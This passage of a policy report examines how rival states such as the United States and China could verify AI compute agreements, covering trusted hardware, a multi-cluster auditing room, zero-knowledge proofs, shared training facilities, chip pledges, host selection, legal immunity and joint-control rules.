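Kütt and Glaser built their own information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its main processor, the 6502, has about 4,200 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed and mapped the whole chip and built a working copy from separate transistors. The chip's designers in the 1970s had no reason to plant a backdoor for a future nuclear inspection. The device could detect subtle differences in radiation in two or three minutes, though it was tested on ordinary laboratory sources, not warheads.

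A chip this simple couldn't re-run an AI model. Producing one token with a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 13 billion multiplications. At 10,000 multiplications a second, a generous estimate for a 6502, one token would take about 15 days and an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 80 years. The chip could still do small jobs, such as comparing two hashes or controlling a lock.

Chips range in complexity from the 6502 to Nvidia's latest products. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image older, single-layer chips, but that nobody has established how complex a chip can be before imaging stops working. They expect chips that inspectors can check to be slower, especially for AI.

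#### Making the chips together

If engineers from both countries watched a chip being designed and manufactured, they would not have to work out afterwards what was in it. Harack and colleagues think this could work even for advanced chips, but that the companies that design and make them, and those companies' governments, would strongly resist it. TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets that the engineers would see, and US export controls are meant to keep China from catching up in this technology.

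A joint factory using older methods would expose fewer secrets. Its chips would be slower, but perhaps fast enough for a shared facility that checks only samples of inference. An audit that took ten days instead of one would still be useful under many agreements. Re-running large parts of a training run on them would be much less practical, because that already takes thousands of modern chips.

#### Putting a small guard beside a powerful chip

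Another proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a small secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the data going in and out of the chip against agreed rules. In some versions, it could also disable the AI chip if it detected a violation. The two sides would have to trust the processor and the enclosure, but not the AI chip, so the method could work with older chips and chips too complex to inspect.

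Baker and colleagues report that a charitable fund gave $4.1 million for research on FlexHEG in 2024. Harack and colleagues describe FlexHEG as more speculative than confidential computing. Its strongest versions would require companies to redesign the hardware around the AI chip. A processor fast enough to keep up with that chip would be far more complicated than a 6502, so FlexHEG reduces the trust problem but doesn't remove it.

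### A design without a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make advanced processors that two rival states can both trust. In Cankaya's 2026 design, each side uses its own computers and checks the other's results. The only parts that both sides have to trust are ones that do no computing, such as walls, one-way optical links and passive splitters.

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. It has no chip or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. If they need to take one to a laboratory, they can replace it with a spare.

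The auditing room at the Prover's site would contain at least three small clusters, each with its own air gap. The Prover would trust one, the Verifier another, and a third party yet another. The clusters' parts and software should come from different sources, so that the same flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

#### Following one result through the room

Suppose a Chinese data centre answers a user's question in March, and the Americans choose to check that answer in June.

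1. In March, a network tap hashes the traffic that carries the answer, and both governments store the hashes. The Chinese side keeps the traffic itself and an index of what it contains.
2. In June, the Americans send one of the hashes into the auditing room, along an optical link that works in only one direction.
3. The Chinese side supplies the matching traffic, the model, and the details needed to repeat the calculation. Splitters send the same data to all three clusters.
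4. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hash and repeats the calculation. It then checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on the approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and the result can leave only if they agree. If everything is in order, the result may contain nothing except the original hash.
6. The result passes through a Chinese relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light. This removes any message hidden in the light itself, and the relay can change the timing too. A splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to the American cluster, which checks that the relay hasn't altered the result.

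Neither side alone can make the room release a false pass, because the other clusters would disagree. But either side can block a result, including one that shows it has cheated. The two sides would have to investigate every disagreement, and Cankaya leaves the procedure to negotiators. A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, would count as a failed check. A calculation that gives a different answer would be more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

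Disagreements can also leak secrets, just as deliberate crashes can. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit, but the choice of which audit to spoil could carry more information. Picking one audit out of 10,000 conveys about 13 bits, so 20 carefully chosen faults could leak a 256-bit key. The limit on unexplained faults would therefore have to be very low. The third party's cluster would help the rivals see whose machine was causing the disagreements.

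#### Small devices that direct powerful ones

Each cluster needs fast chips to repeat the calculation, and even its owner may not fully trust them. Cankaya therefore gives the security-critical work to a small device that the owner does trust. This device sends the inputs to the fast chip but withholds the Prover's declared answer, so a compromised chip can't simply copy it. The device then compares the fast chip's answer with the declared one.

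The Prover may be able to get around this, because it supplies the inputs and could try to hide the false answer in them. To prevent that, the owner would need to limit the format of the inputs and repeat some work on different chips. Still, researchers have already built a prototype, called TrustGuard, in which a small, simple "sentry" checks a powerful processor's work before releasing its output. They described the sentry's circuits in 3,543 lines of code, few enough that engineers could hope to prove the design correct.

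China would face an extra difficulty when checking American models. It could use Nvidia chips controlled by its own small device, or it could use Chinese chips and imitate how Nvidia's chips round numbers. Cankaya has shown with a small model that software can do this, but hasn't yet made the software efficient. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip could take around 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, one chip would need 35 days to re-run the 300 answers that took five minutes in the earlier example. A few dozen chips could finish in a day, so the slowdown would be tolerable for checking inference, but it would be hopeless for checking large training runs.

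#### How it compares with a neutral facility

| | Neutral shared facility | Auditing room at the Prover's site |
|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Encrypted records leave the Prover's site, but the facility can hide the Verifier's tests from the Prover | Records stay on site, but the Prover may see the Verifier's tests |
| **Speed** | Large deliveries can take days | Data travel a short distance, but imitating the Prover's chips could be slow |
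| **Cost** | One site that serves many data centres | Perhaps three racks at every data centre, plus guards |
| **Host risk** | The host state could interfere with both sides' material | The Prover could lock out the Verifier or seize its machines |
| **Hardest problem** | Finding chips that both sides trust | Stopping tiny leaks from computers that the Verifier controls |

The auditing room seems to protect the Prover's models better, since nobody could intercept a delivery and decrypt it years later. But the Verifier's computers would process those models unencrypted, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Every data centre would also need its own room, which would create more places where something could go wrong.

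The Verifier's secrets would be less safe. The clusters can check each other's verdicts only if they run the same tests, and Cankaya's design lets the Prover watch what the Verifier sends into the room. This matters little when the test is whether a model is on an approved list, but a great deal when the test uses secret questions about biological weapons, which a neutral facility could keep from the Prover.

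Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Three racks of 72 chips, at $30,000 a chip, would cost about $6.5 million. That is about 0.1% of the price of the chips in a 200,000-chip data centre, well within Cankaya's target of less than 1%. This estimate leaves out the taps, the building work and the guards.

Nobody has built the complete system. Engineers still have to work out how to install and power the clusters without giving either side a way to break into them. They also need an alarm that goes off when two clusters produce different results, and the small trusted devices may need custom hardware. Even making a chip that one country's own security agencies will trust can take years.

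The two designs could be combined. Cankaya leaves open whether each data centre should have its own auditing room or several should send their records to a shared one. A neutral shared facility could install three separately trusted clusters and connect them with splitters, so the two sides wouldn't have to wait for a chip they both trust. Fewer rooms would need guarding, but the data centres would have to send their records to the facility, and the two sides would still need a way to hide the Verifier's tests.

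### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the auditing room unnecessary for some checks. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and then asks you which happened. If you were guessing, the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers your friend can be almost certain that the balls differ, without learning which one is red.

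For AI, the statement could be that the model with one hash produced the answer with another hash. The Prover would generate the proof on its own chips, and the Verifier would check it on a computer at home. Neither would have to trust the other's hardware, and no device the Verifier controls would hold the Prover's secrets.

The main drawback is the amount of computing needed. Cankaya bases an estimate on zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Running that pass without a proof would take the chip around a third of a second at half its maximum speed, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long.

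Checking a small random sample would still require few extra chips. The data centre in the earlier example has 200,000 chips and produces 17 billion answers a day. One chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 chips could produce about 11,000, enough to check one request in 1.6 million. If all the proofs were valid, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule. The 100 chips would add only 0.05% to the fleet. But 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests a day, so this method, like any other random check, is weak against rare violations.

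The estimate also assumes a small model. Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as much computing, because the computing needed in zkLLM's tests grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. The same guarantee would then need 1,000 chips. Nobody has shown that the square-root pattern continues for such large models.

A valid proof would show that the declared model produced the answer, but not that the answer was harmless. The Prover would also have to prove that a screening program had approved the answer. The arithmetic also differs, because zero-knowledge proofs use whole numbers while AI chips usually use rounded decimals. In zkLLM's tests, converting to whole numbers made a 13-billion-parameter model only about 0.1% worse at predicting text by a standard measure. But the answers wouldn't always match the chip's exactly, which would again give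 a dishonest Prover somewhere to hide information. Reproducing the chip's rounding inside the proof would fix this, but nobody yet knows how to do it efficiently.

Researchers are making these proofs faster and more private. An earlier system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a model with 81 million parameters. A survey that Cankaya cites found that specialised hardware could make proofs 10 to 100 times faster. Most systems for AI require the Prover to reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its parts. A newer method hides everything except the model's approximate size, but so far it works only for convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images.

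Proving training is much less practical. If proofs of training had the same 2,000-fold overhead, proving even a thousandth of a run would take twice as much computing as the run itself. The Verifier would still have to check training by re-execution, which would require a room and chips it could trust.

The proofs also depend on cryptography, and if someone breaks it, a Prover could produce convincing proofs of false statements. Some types of proof should resist quantum computers, but they are larger. As with the facility's encryption, the two governments should choose a system they can replace, and they should keep the original records in case they need to check them again.

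## Training AI inside shared facilities

Checking a large training run takes thousands of chips in a facility that both sides trust. If two states build such a facility, they could do the training itself there. Harack and colleagues suggest this as a more ambitious use for a neutral data centre, and think states might move chips there gradually, each matching the other's steps.

Training AI inside shared facilities could take two forms. In hosted training, an American company would train its model in one locked hall and a Chinese company would train its own in another. The two governments would share the outer walls, the guards and the auditing machines, but neither would get the other's model, so the halls would have to be very well isolated from each other. In a joint project, the rival states would train one model together and share the model or its benefits, so they would have to agree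 on what to build and who may use it.

In a hosted run, the American company might send its code and data to its hall in encrypted form, readable only by its own machines. It could change the code as often as it liked, because the hall would be sealed and network taps at the entrance would record all traffic. Checkpoints would travel down a short cable to the auditing machines, which would re-run randomly chosen segments of the training and test the finished model. The model would then either stay in the hall and serve users from there, or leave under a lock that needs keys from both sides. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping pods at least a few feet from other hardware so that nearby equipment can't easily pick up their emissions, but two rivals sharing a building would probably want much more distance.

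### Proposals for a joint laboratory

People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European countries pool money for particle physics. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a forum post, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. The label is vague, since some of these would only test models while others would build them.

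The most modest proposals would centralise research. The Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would give safety researchers from many countries computing power, engineers and access to advanced models, but companies would still build those models. Chatham House points out that such a body would need privileged access to the companies' models and training data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes another version, which would just supply computing power to any large AI research project.

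*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes centralising the training of frontier models, but only for mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers". These countries would pool their chips, researchers and specialist data to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI. The United States and China would continue developing AI separately.

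Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further, proposing that nine founding members, led by the United States, ban frontier training outside a joint project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN because AGI is likely to be mainly a commercial technology, not a scientific one. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centre capacity. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. The founders'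 leaders would also have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

The most centralised proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published in 2023. It would ban advanced AI development everywhere except one facility, where overseers could stop a training run at the first sign of a dangerous ability. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar "singular" project as one type of agreement states might want to verify. Scher and colleagues, whose draft would move most chips into monitored sites, want to halt this kind of development instead. They would consider a globally monitored project only once researchers had a long record of solving the relevant safety problems.

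Few of these plans are meant for rivals. Abecassis and colleagues leave out both the United States and China, while Forethought invites China to join but assumes the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder. Still, the split keys and shutdown switches in these plans show that even allies would want protection from each other.

### Is it easier to check models where they are trained?

Harack and colleagues claim four advantages for putting large amounts of computing in neutral data centres. One is that when AI is trained inside the facility, nothing has to leave the building for an audit. In the earlier example, where the training happened elsewhere, a company had to send 2.8 petabytes of encrypted training records to the facility, and a spy could have copied them on the way.

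A hosted site may also make checking the training cheaper and faster. In the same example, re-running a tenth of the training needed a separate $300 million set of chips for another 90 days. At a hosted site, the auditors could borrow all 100,000 training chips and finish in nine days. But a backdoor in those chips could affect both the training and the check, so the auditors would want to repeat at least some of the work on different hardware.

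Training in a shared facility avoids having to move the training records, but the finished model is harder to keep there because the company wants to use it. If customers reach the model over a network, the facility needs a large permanent connection, which attackers could use to break in and spies could use to send data out. If the company moves the model to its own data centre, someone has to check that the copy running there is the one that passed inspection.

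Harack and colleagues also expect the Verifier to trust a neutral site more than the Prover's own data centre, even if the Prover tries hard to be open. This seems right for a small site that both sides have watched since construction began. A large site is harder to trust. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 100,000 chips would have about 23 faults a day, and each repair would bring people and spare parts into a sealed hall. If the operators left broken chips in place until an annual visit, they could lose about 8% of their capacity by then.

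The third claimed advantage is that inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres using satellite images and permits, covers 99 large AI sites, most of them in the United States. Together they can supply their computers with 15.7 gigawatts. If states moved a tenth of that capacity into shared facilities, it would fit into one or two sites as big as the largest of these, but inspectors would still have to monitor the other nine-tenths. They would have far fewer sites to watch only if states moved most of their AI computing, which states would presumably do last.

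### Chips as a pledge

The remaining advantage is that states have a stronger reason to stay in the agreement, because a state that leaves could lose chips it keeps in a neutral country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) compares this to escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Chips suit this purpose better than money because their owner can use them from home, so they can stay abroad indefinitely. Money has to be returned eventually, and the owner could break the promise the next day.

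How well the pledge works depends on how much each state puts in. For example, state A might have 100 units of computing and state B 20. This is close to the real ratio between the United States and China, which Abecassis and colleagues estimate have about 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing.

| Each state commits | Then | A has | B has | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
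| 10% of its computing | The site is lost | 90 | 18 | 5 to 1 |
| 10 units | The site is lost | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 10% of its computing | B seizes the site | 90 | 30 | 3 to 1 |
| 10% of its computing | A seizes the site | 102 | 18 | 5.7 to 1 |

If each side contributes ten units, B gives up half of everything it has. If the site burned down, A would be further ahead than before, so B would have reason to fear that A might start the fire. Equal contributions could also be lopsided in practice. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Contributing that much would be a major sacrifice for China, but it is only about 5% of the capacity of the largest American site.

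B should therefore insist on equal percentages, so that neither state could improve its relative position by destroying the site. But A would contribute five times as many chips as B, and B could gain a lot by seizing them. A would want the site to be far from B's army and would want a way to disable the machines quickly. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device in the facility that can store data. If A destroyed the chips before B's soldiers reached them, the ratio would return to 5 to 1 and B would have gained nothing by attacking.

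Equal percentages work poorly as a punishment, though. If A breaks the agreement and everyone loses the site, B loses the same share as A, so a government that cares only about its lead is not punished. For the penalty to work, the innocent side would have to get its chips back. A would then have 90 units to B's 20, or 4.5 to 1. If B left instead, the ratio would be 100 to 18, or about 5.6 to 1. These penalties are reasonably balanced, but somebody would have to decide which state was at fault.

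#### How large a pledge?

Pledging ten per cent of its chips is probably not enough to stop a determined government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that major states have no reason to abandon an agreement as long as they expect to gain less from leaving than they would lose in security from its collapse. A pledge adds to the loss, but perhaps not for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, five weeks from now state A would need only 90 units of computing to do what takes 100 today. If A had pledged half its chips, the delay would be seven or eight months, which might give other countries time to react.

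Larger pledges would make the site more tempting to seize. If both states committed 40%, the site would hold 48 units, and B could match A by seizing it. Above 40%, seizing it would put B ahead. Several sites in different countries would be much harder to seize at once, so as the pledge grew, it would make sense to open new sites instead of enlarging the first.

Patell and Guest see similar difficulties in setting the amount pledged, which must be small enough for a government to accept but large enough to restrain it. They warn that a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that had become far richer through AI, and suggest that the amount could rise as the economy grows. A state with very powerful AI might also take its chips back by force. If the people holding the chips could destroy them as soon as they noticed an attack on another country, the aggressor would have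 to attack them and that country at the same time, which is harder.

The parties would also have to agree on how to measure each state's contribution. A state required to send 10% of its chips would be tempted to send its oldest ones, so the agreement should measure computing power rather than the number of chips, and update the figure often.

### Size, cost and construction time

A facility used only for audits could be much smaller than a training site. With 1,000 H100s, it would need about 1.25 megawatts, roughly what 1,000 American homes use, and its chips would cost about $30 million. Both figures are about a thousand times higher for large training sites.

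Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, with the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures cover only the computers; cooling and other equipment add another 20–50%. Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

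Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI put the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion in May 2026. Horinger, with 170 megawatts, cost an estimated $6.4 billion, a roughly similar amount per megawatt. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. If these companies had to put a tenth of that into shared facilities, they would spend $67 billion on them in a single year.

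Cost estimates for a joint project differ widely. Abecassis and colleagues projected in November 2025 that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. The New Carlisle site had already cost more than $20.6 billion by May 2026, although that total may cover more than a cluster. Forethought, extrapolating from the growth in computing, suggests that the largest run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Pooling money would be more useful at that price, but few legislatures would vote for it.

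Harack and colleagues say construction could start immediately, but they know of no publicly available solution to some of the security problems, which joint inspection makes worse. Getting electricity may take longer than constructing the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that even in the United States, one of the fastest countries for this, getting power and a grid connection can take years in some areas. An auditing site could often use an existing commercial building's connection, but a gigawatt site could not. Many otherwise suitable neutral countries may not have a gigawatt to spare.

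Delay matters because the largest sites keep getting larger. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a shared facility designed to match today's record but opened two years from now would have about 9% of the largest site's capacity by then. It might still be useful as a pledge, but nobody would train their best models there anymore.

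### Too much power in one place

Whoever controlled a joint project with no competitors might control the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought thinks a coalition would limit any one country's power better than a purely American project, but would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies do.

Its safeguards would help but have gaps. Splitting an encrypted model between nine governments protects the stored copies, but the chips have to decrypt the model to run it, so a country that took over a working data centre might be able to bypass the other key holders. Since any six founders can decrypt the model, six could do so without the United States unless the keys followed the same rules as the votes. If any one government can use the shutdown switches, a quarrel with one member could stop the whole project.

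Hosted training concentrates much less power than a single joint project, because each state keeps its own model and no single body controls them all. An auditing facility concentrates even less, since the Prover keeps its own hardware. Both are less useful to people who want a single project so that its developers can slow down without fear of being overtaken.

Concentrating chips in a few sites also makes them easier to attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, and that air defences may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Spreading the chips across several countries would reduce the damage from any one strike, but would lose some of the benefit of having fewer sites to inspect.

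Many governments would object to the very idea of hosting, because it gives foreigners power over something those governments consider vital. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and aren't sure that it should. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the new American-Chinese dialogue to be limited to exchanging technical advice, without access to American models. A small first pledge would be easier to accept, since a state that moved 2% of its computing would still control the rest. But it would deter very little, so it would mainly be useful as practice.

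### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

Companies already worry about sharing buildings. Lawfare advises firms with frontier AI to find out who their neighbours are before renting space in a foreign data centre, because losses from stolen secrets could far exceed the savings from a cheap site. In a hosted facility, the neighbour would be the main rival. Everyone would know this from the start and could design the halls accordingly, which a company can't expect in an ordinary rented building.

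A company using a hosted site would also need to protect its finished model, which would be more valuable to a thief than any single training record. It could move the model off site as soon as the tests were over and erase the copies left there. That would shorten the period of risk, but keeping the model on site was one of the reasons for training there.

Partners in a joint project would see each other's work. Forethought proposes hiring one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. If Chinese engineers worked beside them, they would learn how American companies train their models, and could use those methods at home without copying any files. American engineers would likewise learn Chinese methods. This seems tolerable between allies, or for safety research that everyone wants to spread. The United States and China would probably accept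 it only if both governments believed that racing was more dangerous than losing their secrets.

### What would stay at home

Armed forces are unlikely to train or run their most sensitive models in a building with foreign guards. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors can visit them without learning military secrets, but this doesn't solve the problem for the military's own AI.

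In a speculative proposal by Harack and colleagues, both sides would inspect a small data centre built into an ordinary shipping container, seal it, and let its owner take it to a secret location. The container would keep sending signals to show that nobody had opened it. States could agree to train models only at large, known sites and use the containers only to run finished ones. A state that left the agreement would put its training sites at risk but keep the AI it needed to defend itself. Its rival would also have less reason to attack first, because some containers would probably survive.

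The signals could reveal where the containers are. A rival might set off a small earth tremor or an electromagnetic pulse, note exactly when each container's sensors reacted, and repeat this from a few places to locate the containers. Shielding and less precise sensors would help. Even so, an armed force would be taking a serious risk to reassure its enemy, and might agree to reveal only very general information.

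Civilian training could also continue elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that developers could evade monitored data centres in general by training a forbidden model in an ordinary or secret one. A state might send last year's models to the shared facility and train its best ones at home. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a joint laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies unless those companies pause. This is plausible because the largest sites are growing so fast that a laboratory with a tenth of the record computing power would have only as much as the leaders had almost two years earlier.

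An agreement could deal with this by requiring every training run above a certain size to take place in a shared facility. The Verifier would still need evidence from chip registers, power readings and network taps that no such run was happening anywhere else. This check would be somewhat simpler than before, because a site allowed only to run finished models can be sealed off more tightly than one also allowed to train them.

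## Who hosts, runs and can leave a shared facility

Whether a shared facility only audits AI models or also trains them, it has to be in some country, and that country has courts, police and an army. Somebody also has to hire the staff, pay the bills and settle disputes. Guards and encryption can make a model hard to steal, but the two sides still have to agree on who may enter the building and what happens to a model if its owner leaves the agreement.

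### Choosing a host

Harack and colleagues point out that a host state has an advantage even if foreign guards protect the site, as they do at an embassy. The host can limit which people and equipment reach the building, monitor the signals leaving it and, as a last resort, take the site by force. This advantage reassures the host but worries the other side.

| Location | For the Prover | For the Verifier |
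|---|---|---|
| **Prover's territory** | Its records stay at home | The Prover could rig the tests, steal the secret questions or lock the gate |
| **Verifier's territory** | The Verifier could copy or seize its model | It can trust the results more, and its questions are safer |
| **Neutral state** | Its records have to travel, but not to its rival | Its questions have to travel too, and the host might favour the Prover |
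| **Several states** | No single host can block its audits | It can repeat a disputed test elsewhere, but has more sites to guard |

One side's secrets are sometimes more valuable than the other's. If the Verifier checks a military model against fairly ordinary rules, the Prover has much more to lose, and it might be reasonable to hold the audit on the Prover's territory. If the Verifier also brings expensive secret tests, each side has good reason to object to the other's territory, which is the argument for a neutral host.

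In a two-way agreement, each state could instead host the audits of the other's models. A government that seized its rival's model would risk losing its own. This kind of mutual deterrence would fail if one government had much less at stake or expected to win the AI race within months.

A neutral host might use the facility to put pressure on both rivals. Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting would bring much diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries each had a facility. But Brookings, writing about American AI data centres abroad, warns that a host could gain leverage over American decisions, and that the United States would struggle to escape it because moving is so expensive.

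The size of the site probably explains much of this disagreement. The two sides could move an auditing site with 1,000 chips, but moving a gigawatt training site would take years. But even a small site could give its host leverage if it were the only place where companies could get new models approved. The host could delay a valuable product for weeks by insisting on a fire inspection. With three sites of equal size in three countries, closing one would leave two-thirds of the capacity.

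The host also risks being attacked. After Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in March 2026, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. The United States and China would have some reason not to bomb a building that contained their own chips, but a third country at war with either of them might target it.

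### Why a neutral address isn't enough

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments in more than 120 countries. In 1970, the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought it. They weakened the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the foreign owners since 1993.

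Many customers trusted the company partly because it was Swiss, though the Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. A host country's reputation is therefore poor evidence that a facility is neutral, and the host government may not warn either side about a secret it has discovered. The two rivals would still have to inspect everything themselves.

The parties to an agreement would also have to ask who operates the building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Chinese companies operated 8%, which accounted for 5% of the value. These are rough estimates, because many projects published little information and about a third of the value had no identifiable operator.

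The United States and China both have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored abroad, so the operator of a shared facility should come from neither country. If Amazon ran a facility in a neutral country, an American court could order it to produce Chinese records. Alibaba would pose the same problem for the United States. The two sides should also check the operator's owners and main suppliers.

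The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a current example of one country hosting data centres while another operates them. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build AI data centres there and in Saudi Arabia. The UAE agreement included what The Cipher Brief describes as the largest AI campus outside the United States. The plan was for five gigawatts of capacity, with American companies operating the data centres.

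Some American politicians worried that China might gain access to the chips and data through the Gulf states. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing the partnership, with security measures and safeguards to keep the two Gulf countries from overtaking America in computing power. These concerns arose even with a friendly host and American operators, so a site with Chinese guards would face much stronger opposition in Washington. China has no say in running the UAE campus, so the project provides evidence about dividing work between a host and an operator, but not about joint control by rivals. The project would also make it harder for the UAE to present itself to China as a neutral host.

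### Immunity and liability

A treaty can protect a data centre from the host country's courts and police. Estonia signed one with Luxembourg in 2017 to create what Estonia calls a data embassy, which keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg state data centre so the Estonian government can keep working if an attack destroys its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without permission, and they may not search or seize what is there.

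A shared facility could use similar rules, but its host would have more reason to break them. Estonia and Luxembourg are both members of the European Union and NATO, and Luxembourg has little to gain from reading Estonia's land register, whereas the contents of a shared facility would be far more valuable to its host.

Each party would also have to change its own laws, because protection from the host's courts wouldn't stop other countries' courts from demanding the facility's data. For example, an American judge hearing a copyright case might order an AI company to hand over test results from it.

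Staff would need some immunity too, or the host could arrest a technician to obtain a password. But full immunity would let a technician steal a model and fly home without fear of prosecution. A reasonable compromise would limit immunity to official duties and require each government to prosecute its own citizens for theft or let the host do so.

Deciding who pays for a leak would be harder. The partners in the International Space Station, including the United States and Russia, promised in 1998 not to sue each other over most damage. A shared facility could copy this rule for fires and broken chips. But the promise doesn't cover claims over deliberate misconduct or intellectual property, and a stolen model would involve both.

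A company that lost a model might claim billions of dollars, and proving who took it could require both governments to reveal intelligence sources. Having each government compensate its own companies may be more practical. The facility would then stop accepting new records until the two sides had found the leak.

### Who has to agree to what

Even if both sides must consent to whatever enters or leaves, they still have to decide who runs the machines. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work according to what each side fears. In their trusted clusters, the Verifier would supply, guard and operate the machines, because it worries about false results. The Prover would supervise the operators and control what leaves, because it worries about theft.

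When two states check each other, these roles swap with every audit. The facility would need two sets of machines, or one set that both sides had inspected and operated together. The two sides would also need different rules for different decisions. One possible set is:

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Letting in people, equipment or code | Both sides |
| Starting a test and releasing its result | Both sides, before the test starts |
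| Unlocking a model that has passed | Both sides |
| Deleting one side's secrets | The side that owns them |
| Wiping the whole facility in an emergency | Either side |

The Prover should have to agree before the test begins to release the result, whether it is a pass or a failure. If it could withhold consent after seeing the result, it would release only passes.

Each side would have the right to wipe the machines without the other's consent, because an attacker could get inside before the other side responded. A Prover could use this right to destroy evidence, but it would still have the original records outside the facility, and the Verifier would still have the commitments. The rules could therefore require the Prover to deliver the records again within a week, and count the audit as failed if it didn't.

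If the facility encrypts everything in storage, it can make the data unreadable within minutes by deleting the keys and cutting the power, which leaves the chips intact. Physically destroying the chips should require a much clearer emergency, because a false alarm at a site with 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million.

#### Breaking a deadlock

Two-party consent lets either side stop the facility by doing nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines a similar problem with rules built into AI chips. In its basic design, all the major states have to sign every change to the rules, and each version expires after a few months so nobody can keep using an old one. But if renewal also needed every signature, one state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

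The proposed solution is to require every signature to change the rules but fewer, perhaps only one, to extend them. A state could then cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Both sides can see which version is running in a single building, so the method should work better for a shared facility than for millions of separate chips.

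Keeping an old test in use until both sides agree to replace it would favour whichever side wanted weaker tests. If one government blocked a new test for dangerous biological knowledge, the facility would keep using last year's test, which might not cover some abilities of newer models. The two sides could limit the damage by agreeing that an old test can approve only models below a certain size.

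### Splitting a key

Joint control over a locked model requires a key that neither side has in full. Say the key is 7305. A machine picks a random number from 0 to 9999, such as 4182, and gives it to the Americans. It gives the Chinese 3123, which added to 4182 makes 7305. If the random number is higher than the key, the count starts again at 0 after 9999. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, because the other could be any number in the range. Real keys are far longer but can be split the same way.

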